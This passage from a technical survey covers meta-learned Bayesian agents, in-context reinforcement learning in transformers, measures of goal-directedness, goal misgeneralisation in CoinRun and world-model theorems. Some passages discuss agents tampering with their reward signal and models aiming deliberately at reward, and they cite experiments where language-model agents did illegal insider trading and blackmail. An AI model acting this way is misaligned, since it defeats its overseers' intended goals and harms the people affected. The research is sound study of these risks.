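For example, suppose a network is trained to predict the tosses of coins whose biases are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In training episodes that begin with three heads and one tail, the next toss is heads two thirds of the time, which is the Bayesian prediction, (3 + 1)/(4 + 2). A network that fits these frequencies gives the Bayesian prediction without computing it from the formula. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on this task, and its memory states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts.

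A designer can make the first four premises true by construction, so the argument depends on the fifth, which combines realisability with successful optimisation. Ortega and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. It is harder to satisfy when a network is trained on rewards than when it is trained to predict, because the agent's actions then determine what data it sees. A network that learns too early to pull only the arm that looks best will rarely experience the benefits of exploring. One remedy they describe is to start with a random policy and gradually make it greedy.

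Even a policy that reaches the full optimum in training is optimal only on average over the training distribution. If the agent later meets a different mixture of tasks, it has the wrong prior. It may also respond badly to histories that training rarely or never produced, such as episodes longer than any it trained on.

Meta-learning can also arise without anyone planning it. Ortega and colleagues consider a learner that trains on one endless stream of data. Because it has finitely many memory states, it must return to some state again and again, and each return acts like the start of a new episode. The designer then has little control over what the network learns to do.

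### Comparing trained networks with the exact optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal solutions they could compute. Each episode had 20 steps. They trained a recurrent network ten times on each task and compared it with the exact solution over 500 episodes. The networks' predictions and bandit rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. In the examples they show, this was still true when episodes ran to 30 steps.

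They also tested whether the networks performed the same computation as the optimal agent. Each agent is a state machine, in which each input moves the agent from one memory state to another and produces an output. One machine simulates another if we can translate each state of the second into a state of the first so that the same inputs always give matching states and the same outputs. Two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

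The networks' memory states are long lists of numbers, so matching them exactly is impractical. Mikulik and colleagues instead trained another network to translate one agent's state into the state the other agent had after seeing the same history. They then compared the outputs produced from the translated states with the original outputs.

The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agent accurately, probably because they retain more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they leave the Bayes-optimal agent in the same state, but they may leave a network in two different states. Translating from the network to the Bayes-optimal agent only requires merging those two states, while translating in the other direction would require splitting one state into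 two, which a translation cannot do.

Comparing outputs is essential because states can be too easy to translate. In the bandit tasks, even the states of untrained networks translated well, probably because a random recurrent network gives each history its own state. As with the probes of grid-world agents at the start of this report, information that researchers can read from a network may not affect its choices.

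These results are good evidence for the argument on small tasks, where its fifth premise holds. Mikulik and colleagues note that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it.

### What transformers can learn from their context

A transformer can condition each choice on the history so far, called its context, even though it has no recurrent memory. In-context reinforcement learning means using this context to improve at a new task while the weights stay fixed. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse a way to train transformers to do this by imitation. One algorithm acts in many training environments, and an expert labels each step of the resulting histories with an action for the transformer to copy.

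If the expert knows each environment and always names the optimal action, a network that fits the expert's labels perfectly will do Thompson sampling. In the two-armed example, B is the better arm with probability 5/11 given the history, so B is the correct label about 45 per cent of the time, and the network picks B with that probability. The network also has the same weakness as Thompson sampling. It doesn't learn to look up the right door, because the expert already knows which door is right and never demonstrates looking it up.

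Lin and colleagues bound the difference in total reward between the trained network and Thompson sampling over T steps. Ignoring constants, it is at most

T² · √R · ( √(log N / n) + √ε )

where n is the number of training histories, N measures the size of the network class (along with small factors), and ε is the approximation error. The bound assumes that training finds the best fit to the data. R measures the mismatch between the histories in the data and those that the target algorithm would produce. If the target is deterministic and the data come from random choices between two arms, R is 2^T, or about a million for 20 steps. Training on the target algorithm's own histories reduces R to 1, but the network then learns to do only about as well as that algorithm.

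They also construct transformers that carry out known algorithms. The one for Thompson sampling in linear bandits, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, uses a number of layers that grows roughly as √T. The one for a near-optimal exploration algorithm in MDPs with a finite list of states uses 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps, or 28 when H is 10.

Several papers from 2026 extend this theory. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one simplified attention layer can update a value function and a policy. It also proves that training converges to weights that perform this update if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough.

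Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, study a similar model that writes out its reasoning. Each written step can perform one round of temporal-difference learning on the context. The error in the value estimates shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the amount of experience in the context, so longer reasoning cannot make up for missing data. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far such a context can shrink before the calculation loses accuracy.

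A transformer that can carry out an optimal algorithm may still learn a different one. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained transformers to identify a hidden target by choosing among tools that give noisy evidence at a cost. The networks behaved most like the Bayes-optimal planner when the reward depended on the final outcome, and most like a one-step lookahead rule when the reward measured only the immediate progress from each step.

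Wu and colleagues then varied the discount factor, which sets how much credit an action receives for later progress. At zero, the networks were short-sighted. Once it reached somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, their choices matched the Bayes-optimal planner's more often than the one-step rule's. The same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read plain-English descriptions of the tools. The method identifies which of several candidate algorithms is closest to the network's behaviour, so it does not establish how the network computes its choices.

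### Do trained transformers act on consistent beliefs?

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers trained in practice act like posterior samplers, the ideal in this theory. A posterior sampler updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws an environment from those beliefs and uses a fixed rule to choose an action for that environment. Thompson sampling is one example.

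In these bandits, a posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities for any two histories in which each arm has the same number of pulls and the same total reward. Reordering a history, for example, must not change these probabilities. Chen and colleagues call this sufficient-statistic invariance.

The agent's current action probabilities must also equal their expected future values under its own predictions. This is called the martingale property, and it holds because an agent that expected its belief that an arm is best to rise on average should already have raised it. In the two-armed example, Thompson sampling picks B with probability 0.45. After one pull of B, this rises to 0.68 if the pull succeeds and falls to 0.23 if it fails. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.45.

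Chen and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on bandits with five or ten arms. Some learned from optimal actions, as in Lin and colleagues' analysis. Others also learned to predict rewards, which the martingale test requires. To test invariance, the researchers sorted each history by reward or replaced its rewards with others that had the same totals. Networks whose architecture had been changed to ignore order passed the sorting test but failed when the rewards were replaced. All the other networks failed every invariance test. Together, the networks passed only two of the martingale tests.

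Some of these networks still earned almost the same reward as Thompson sampling. One was trained to continue the histories of a Thompson sampler in bandits with normally distributed rewards, and it earned nearly the same reward even though its action probabilities differed from the sampler's.

The failures may be less serious than they look. With 5,000 samples per test, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the extremely small p-values do not show that the violations are large. A history sorted from lowest to highest reward is also very unlike the training data, and Ortega and colleagues expect agreement with the Bayesian solution only on probable histories.

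In one version of the martingale test, the network learned to predict the reward of the optimal action, which is higher on average than the reward of an arm chosen without knowing whether it is the best. In the two-armed example, B's expected chance of success is 0.5, but it rises to 0.75 if we know that B is the better arm. Even a perfectly trained network of this kind could therefore overestimate rewards in the futures it generates. The network trained on a Thompson sampler's histories doesn't have this problem, but it still failed nearly all its martingale tests.

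Chen and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training can fall short of the optimum in ways that barely affect reward. A network that explores successfully on familiar tasks may therefore lack consistent beliefs, and we cannot rely on Bayesian theory to predict how it will respond to an unusual history. These results do not contradict Ortega and colleagues' argument, which applies only if training reaches the full optimum, or Mikulik and colleagues' findings, which concern recurrent networks on short, typical histories.

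### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent that chooses a bandit arm without knowing which is best can make serious mistakes if it treats that choice as if an expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues analyse this error in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and call the result a delusion. It can arise when a network learns to continue records of expert behaviour and then acts by sampling its own continuations.

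Suppose one of two arms pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. An expert who knows which is better pulls it 99 times in 100. A network trained on the expert's records correctly learns that a pull of the left arm is strong evidence that the left arm is better. Now the network acts alone, starting with even odds on which arm is better, and happens to pull left. If it treats this pull as the expert's, its odds that left is better rise to 99 to 1. If the pull then fails to pay, the odds should fall by a factor of four, to about 25 to 1. The network is therefore likely to pull left again, and each failed pull of the left arm makes it more confident that left is better.

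The network's own choice contains no information about the arms, so only the payment should count as evidence. After one failure, the odds should be 4 to 1 against the left arm, and after ten, about a million to 1.

*Shaking the foundations* proposes avoiding the error by treating the agent's actions as interventions, which reveal something about the world only through their effects. A learner can be taught to do this by acting during training while an expert gives the action that would have been right, much as in DAgger. Lin and colleagues' setting with optimal labels also avoids the error if the algorithm that produces the histories has no hidden knowledge of the environment.

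Treating actions as evidence leads to the delusion only when the expert relied on information that is missing from the record. Much of the text that language models learn from omits things its writers knew. A mechanic's repair log, for example, may name the faulty part without describing the noise that led the mechanic to it. A model that continues such a log may guess a part and then treat its guess as a finding. Reinforcement learning can reduce this problem because it trains the model on the results of its own actions.

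### How language models explore

Early tests on bandits found that language models explored too little. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes three common failures. Models were greedy, settling on the best action they had tried and leaving others untried. They tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the context, even when its reward was low. They also did not always act on what they knew, which the paper calls a knowing-doing gap. Larger models and written reasoning reduced the greediness but did not eliminate it. For example, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters no longer copied the most frequent action but was still very greedy.

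Training on bandits can lower average regret while making some failures more common. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had lower regret after training, but they gave up on the best arm too early more often than the untrained model did. Such failures may not show in the average. For example, a greedy agent with a regret of 2 in nine episodes out of ten and 50 in the tenth averages 6.8, which is lower than the average of a cautious explorer with a regret of 10 in every episode.

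Wording can also change how a language model explores, even when the underlying problem stays the same. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that the names of the actions influenced the models' choices and that negative rewards led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones. They attribute the second effect to the scale of rewards that models learn to expect from their training text. An agent that expects rewards between 0 and 1 would have good reason to try something else after receiving −0.5. If so, the model would be exploring sensibly, but with a prior that does not fit the task.

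## When a trained network can be said to pursue a goal

If we say that a language model explores sensibly but has an ill-fitting prior, we are treating reward as its goal. Such a description is informative only if there are systems it would not apply to, but under the simplest definition of a goal, it applies to every system.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

If a system has a goal whenever its policy is optimal for some reward function, then every system with a deterministic policy has a goal. For any such policy π, let the reward be 1 for taking the action π(s) in each state s and 0 for any other action. The policy then earns 1 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more.

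A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including random ones. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to early work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng. If a system has a goal whenever its behaviour is optimal for some reward, then a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

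The same problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Suppose we see the courier stay at A every day. A courier who wants money but cares little about the future would do this, because staying is optimal for the original payments when γ is below one half. So would a patient courier who hates driving, or one who wants money but has forgotten what C pays. To infer what the courier wants, we first have to assume something about the courier's patience, beliefs and competence.

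Experiments can rule out some explanations. Suppose another courier drives from A to C and stays there, and the company then stops paying for days spent at C. A courier who wants money and knows about the change would now do best to stay at A, for a total of 10, while one who simply likes C would still drive there.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can design such experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that this result assumes an optimal agent that generalises perfectly to every new environment. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models.

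### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He distinguished this intentional stance from the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict it from how the system is built to work.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. Physics describes a falling stone better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. There is a strong case for taking the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by goals,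 towards the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, even when it plays without search, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of weights.

Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour is harder with language models than with animals. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, so its behaviour near an unattended plate is evidence of what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, which means that many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

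Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. Let G be the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible agents, and D the same average over a set of devices, which respond to their inputs by a fixed rule. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent pursued one balloon and sometimes made mistakes. Each possible device reacted only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

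| Observed path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | about 300 million to 1 |
| straight to a balloon | agent | about 900 to 1 |
| to a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | agent | about 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | device | about 12 to 1 |

The agent explanation can therefore fit behaviour that includes mistakes, but it no longer fits all behaviour, because the list of goals is short and excludes "do exactly what the triangle did". However, the calculation uses only what the system did. The experimenters could steer the triangle through any fixed sequence of moves, and a sequence that happened to lead straight to a balloon would count as the work of an agent.

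### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a purpose-made plug, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

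In their main example, a mouse can go left or right on ice, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that learns of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. These changes in behaviour show that the direction of movement is a decision and that its purpose is to get the cheese.

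By this definition, most trained policies are not agents. The courier's network with weights 1, 1 and −1 keeps sending the courier from A to C even if C stops paying. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced different weights for different payments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

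Networks that learn from their context complicate this verdict. A bandit network with fixed weights can switch arms when the payouts change. We can describe this as a new policy or as the same policy responding to a new history, and the definition gives different answers for the two descriptions.

### Measuring goal-directedness on a small grid

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in our predictions of a system's actions when we assume that it pursues a given goal instead of acting at random:

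MEG(π) = max over β of E[ sum over decisions of ( log πβ(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

The expectation is over the behaviour of the policy π, and |A| is the number of actions. The predictor πβ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the Q-function for the proposed goal, softened to allow for imperfect later choices. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the predictor gives every action the same probability, and as β grows it increasingly favours the best action. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, πβ is the most random, so using it adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

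Suppose a mouse in the middle of a three-cell grid sees cheese on the left or the right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has three steps:

1. The best predictor also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or 0.69.
2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random predictor, it is log(1/2) = −0.69.
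3. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69.

Over 20 such choices, the score adds up to 3.9, so the observed moves are typically about 47 times as probable under the goal as under chance. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. Because β can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. A high score can therefore indicate either a goal or its exact opposite.

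If the goal is unknown, MEG can be computed by searching a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The triviality problem returns if that class includes utilities over the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utilities over other variables, such as states. A language model's actions are the text it outputs, so they consider it uninformative to measure the model's goal-directedness towards that text.

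### A thermostat, a fixed sequence and a look-up table

The four proposals disagree even about very simple systems. For MEG, suppose the thermostat chooses whether to heat, and the correct choice always makes the room comfortable. The fixed sequence is that of a toy mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is. The look-up table lists an expert's action in every state.

| | Thermostat | Fixed sequence of actions | Look-up table |
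|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | borderline | no goal needed if the sequence is simple | has a goal if that predicts better than reading the table |
| Orseau and colleagues | about even odds | device if it runs in circles, agent if it leads straight to a balloon | same verdict as the expert |
| Kenton and colleagues | agent only if we include its designers | agent only if we include whoever chose the sequence | agent only if we include whoever fills in the table |
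| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 per decision, towards comfort | 0 towards cheese, 0.69 towards being on the right | same score as the expert |

Three of the proposals depend only on behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a look-up table from a network that computes the same actions by planning. Kenton and colleagues' definition can distinguish them, but only if the planning network learns how the world has changed.

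MEG also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, by which they mean a set of choices that the system itself does not settle. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each depends on such a choice:

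1. An agent has a boundary. We can count a person's stick as part of the person or of the environment. Likewise, we can put a network's random number generator inside or outside the agent, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change as a result.
2. An agent is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues' test for this gives different answers depending on which variables we include in the causal model.
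3. An agent has a goal. Since every system fits some reward, we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
4. An agent adapts. A policy that maps states to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we require it to respond differently to the same input.

They conclude that agency, which requires all four, also depends on the frame.

This conclusion covers every system, but the premises allow for different verdicts only on many or nearly all systems. A system that failed one condition in every frame would not be an agent in any frame. Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

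The answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. We might choose between frames by how well they predict behaviour, which Abel and colleagues mention as one possible principle. In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep one goal throughout, the device explanation was better by about a trillion to 1. If agents could change goals, the agent explanation was better by about 700 trillion to 1. The agent explanation that allowed changes of goal therefore predicted the path far better than either the device explanation or an agent with one fixed goal.

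Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They point out that if a grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good for obtaining cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. MEG is zero in this case, which is reasonable if we read zero as an absence of evidence. They object that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get.

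Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or simply to stop being hungry, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour in one grid. More varied tests can separate these goals, but some finer distinction always remains untested.

### The reward, the predicted goal and the represented goal

A trained network's "goal" may mean the reward used in training, the goal that best predicts the network's behaviour, or something represented inside the network that steers its choices. These can all be different.

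MacDermott and colleagues show that the first two can differ even when a policy is optimal. In a windy grid world with a cliff, they widened the rewarded area from one square to four. The optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. When the method searched for the best-predicting utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that covered only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did.

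*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the same separation when the environment changes. In its experiment with the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

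They called this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout. The agent learned the wrong goal because "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour in the training levels and different behaviour only in the new ones.

Later work supports this explanation. The researchers found that the failure became less common when they placed the coin at random more often in training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20 per cent of the level collected coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy. Its agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, then continued to learn on the new levels without any reward information, and generalised to the coin.

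The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training a policy to near the best average reward can leave it pursuing the wrong goal, whereas approximately minimising its largest expected regret over environments cannot. If the coin is away from the wall in only a few levels, an agent that ignores it there still has a high average reward but gets none in those levels, so its largest regret is as high as possible. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that the theory describes. This approach cannot help if the coin is next to the wall in every level available for training.

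The agent's behaviour in CoinRun does not show that the network represented a goal of reaching the wall, because a simple reactive rule, "move right and jump over obstacles", would produce similar behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in new environments from its behaviour alone, even if a world model is assumed to guide the agent.

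Researchers can instead look inside the network, but they still need a test of what counts as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera that trains a classifier to distinguish networks trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. The method treats training on sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness, but the classifier might be detecting some other effect of that training. The evidence would be stronger if changing the supposed goal inside the network changed the network's behaviour to match.

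### Whether a trained policy aims at reward

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that we should not expect a trained policy to aim at reward. In policy-gradient training, reward is a number in the rule that updates the weights. The update strengthens the computations that led to rewarded actions, and the policy need not represent reward. In CoinRun, for example, a tendency to run right led to the coin in every training level, so training strengthened that tendency.

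The argument also applies to the worry that an agent will tamper with its own reward signal. The policy gradient nearly vanishes for actions that the policy almost never takes, so training does little to encourage tampering that the agent almost never tries, even if it would bring a great deal of reward.

One reply is that this protection depends on poor exploration. If tampering is possible and earns the most reward, the optimal policy tampers. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact softmax policy gradients eventually converge to the optimal value, but convergence can take longer than any real training run, so the theorem does not settle what trained networks will do.

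Another reply is that varied training could favour policies that work out what earns reward. Always running right fails once some levels have the coin elsewhere, and each further variation rules out more such shortcuts. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a model that understood its own training could do well by deliberately aiming at reward. The bandit networks of the previous section are a modest example of policies that track reward. They receive each reward as an input and shift towards the arms that yield more of it, so assuming that they maximise observed reward predicts their behaviour well on new machines from the training distribution.

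Turner's argument is also weaker for agents that choose actions by comparing predicted rewards, such as AIXI, which is designed to seek reward. The argument is strongest when a policy never observes its reward and a simpler tendency earns just as much in training.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these possibilities by splitting a model's average error into the gap between its behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. The paper raises the concern that more capable models may close the first gap, so that mistakes in the objective account for most of the remaining error.

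### Measurements in language models

A language model usually receives its goal in words, so researchers can ask how fully it pursues the goal it was given. Failure alone is poor evidence, because the model may lack the necessary skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

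The achievable score is what the model would get if it fully used the skills it shows on separate subtasks. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 centimetres tall on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17 but its towers average 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

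The blocks' heights are unknown at first, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful model should measure several times and take the average. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks, with 30 runs per setting. All the models measured less often when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them.

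Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the study excluded reasoning models because they often invented the environment's responses. A low score may reflect a competing goal, such as giving short answers, which training may have encouraged.

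Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with an examination of the network's internals. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cross grids that it could see in full. It chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the task guided the model's choices rather than the particular layout.

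The model also reached the goal in every run where it first had to collect a key and open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The goal "reach the goal square" therefore predicts most of the model's behaviour, but not its systematic tendency to move towards keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from an association in the training text, where keys usually help a player progress.

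Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, the probe identified 75.7 per cent of cells correctly, and even on the largest grids it placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed one. They infer that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

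Two of their other results weaken this inference. The model's moves were optimal for the real grid about 87 per cent of the time and for the reconstructed grid about 82.5 per cent, so the reconstruction is not a better guide to its choices overall. They also tried replacing activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Altering a single layer at the positions the probe read did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. The model uses the goal's location, but the experiment does not show that it uses the representation the probe found.

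An agent may also drift from a goal over time. In a simulated stock-trading test, *Technical Report* (2025) separately scores drift by action, when the agent buys stocks that serve a competing goal, and drift by inaction, when it keeps stocks that it bought for a temporary goal after that goal has ended. A test that counted only purchases would miss drift by inaction.

Rewording a prompt is a harder test of whether a model has a stable goal. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that paraphrasing a scenario changed a language-model agent's rate of illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points. It also cites a blackmail experiment in which calling the agent "the AI system" instead of using a name had a larger effect than removing the conflict between its goal and its situation. A goal defined over outcomes can explain these shifts only if the new wording also changes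 how the model represents the situation. For these agents, a description that correctly identifies the assigned goal but omits the prompt's wording can predict behaviour poorly.

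## Whether a competent agent must contain a model of its world

To pursue a goal well, an agent usually needs some knowledge of how the world responds to its actions. Several theorems are meant to make this precise by showing that any sufficiently competent agent must contain a model of its world.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many things, including physical simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Most of the theorems below use the term more narrowly, to mean information from which we can recover the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

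### The Good Regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made the best-known early claim of this kind in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning it has the same structure.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the setting with three random variables: the state of a system, the action a regulator takes after observing that state, and the output that the state and action together produce. The regulator succeeds if it makes the output as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. For example, a regulator that cools a room in hot weather and heats it in cold weather might keep the temperature at exactly 20 degrees. It takes a different action for each kind of weather, so its behaviour corresponds to the weather.

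The theorem does not guarantee such a match. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator has a deterministic policy. That policy can be constant. Suppose a stream with a varying flow feeds a tank, and the regulator can shut the inlet. Always keeping it shut holds the water level perfectly steady, and no rule is simpler. The regulator's actions then carry no information about the stream.

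The 1970 paper is also hard to interpret. *Fixing the good regulator theorem* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck because the 1970 paper doesn't state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* criticises that paper's misleading claims and non-standard notation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem has little direct use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

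### Later versions of the idea

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Ruffini (2025) describes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* as a standard basis for robust control. It mainly concerns linear systems. To cancel a certain kind of disturbance perfectly and robustly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, when a car is climbing a long, even slope, its cruise control faces a constant extra load. If the control pushes only in proportion to the current speed error, the car settles slightly below the set speed, because with no error there would be no extra push. A control that also adds up past errors can keep pushing when the error is zero, because its running total then stays constant, as the load does.

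*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having suitable beliefs about its environment, which it updates roughly as a Bayesian would. This interpretation is optional, and the model it attributes to the agent need not match the true environment. The result is therefore closer to Dennett's intentional stance than to a claim about internal structure.

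Ruffini measures a regulator's success by Δ, the number of bits by which turning it on shortens the shortest description of the output. Let M be the number of bits of information that the regulator and the world share. Under a prior that favours short programs, like AIXI's, each possible pair of world and regulator has a probability, given the output, of at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large Δ very probably shares information with its world. There is reason for caution about this conclusion, because the bound applies to each pair separately. In the tank example, shutting the inlet would work equally well for a huge number of different streams, so the pairs that share little information could still be likely in total.

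### Why one goal reveals little and many reveal much

The Good Regulator theorem concerns a single aim, and a change to the courier's problem shows why a single aim reveals so little. Suppose floods often block the road from B, so that a courier who sets out from B reaches C with probability P and otherwise remains at B, unpaid. Everything else is as before, with γ = 0.9.

Staying at B forever is worth 10. Setting out every day until the road is open is worth 18P/(0.1 + 0.9P), which exceeds 10 when P is above 1/9. If we know all the other details and see an optimal courier set out, we learn only that P is at least 1/9.

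Suppose the company gradually raises the pay for staying at B, and we ask each time what the courier would do. If P is 0.3, setting out is worth 14.6, so the courier stops setting out once a day at B pays more than 1.46. The two options are equally good at that point, so we can calculate P exactly from it. We can find the point by using a series of goals, since each goal gives only one comparison.

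### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues built a general theorem on this idea. It makes the following assumptions:

- The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities do not change over time.
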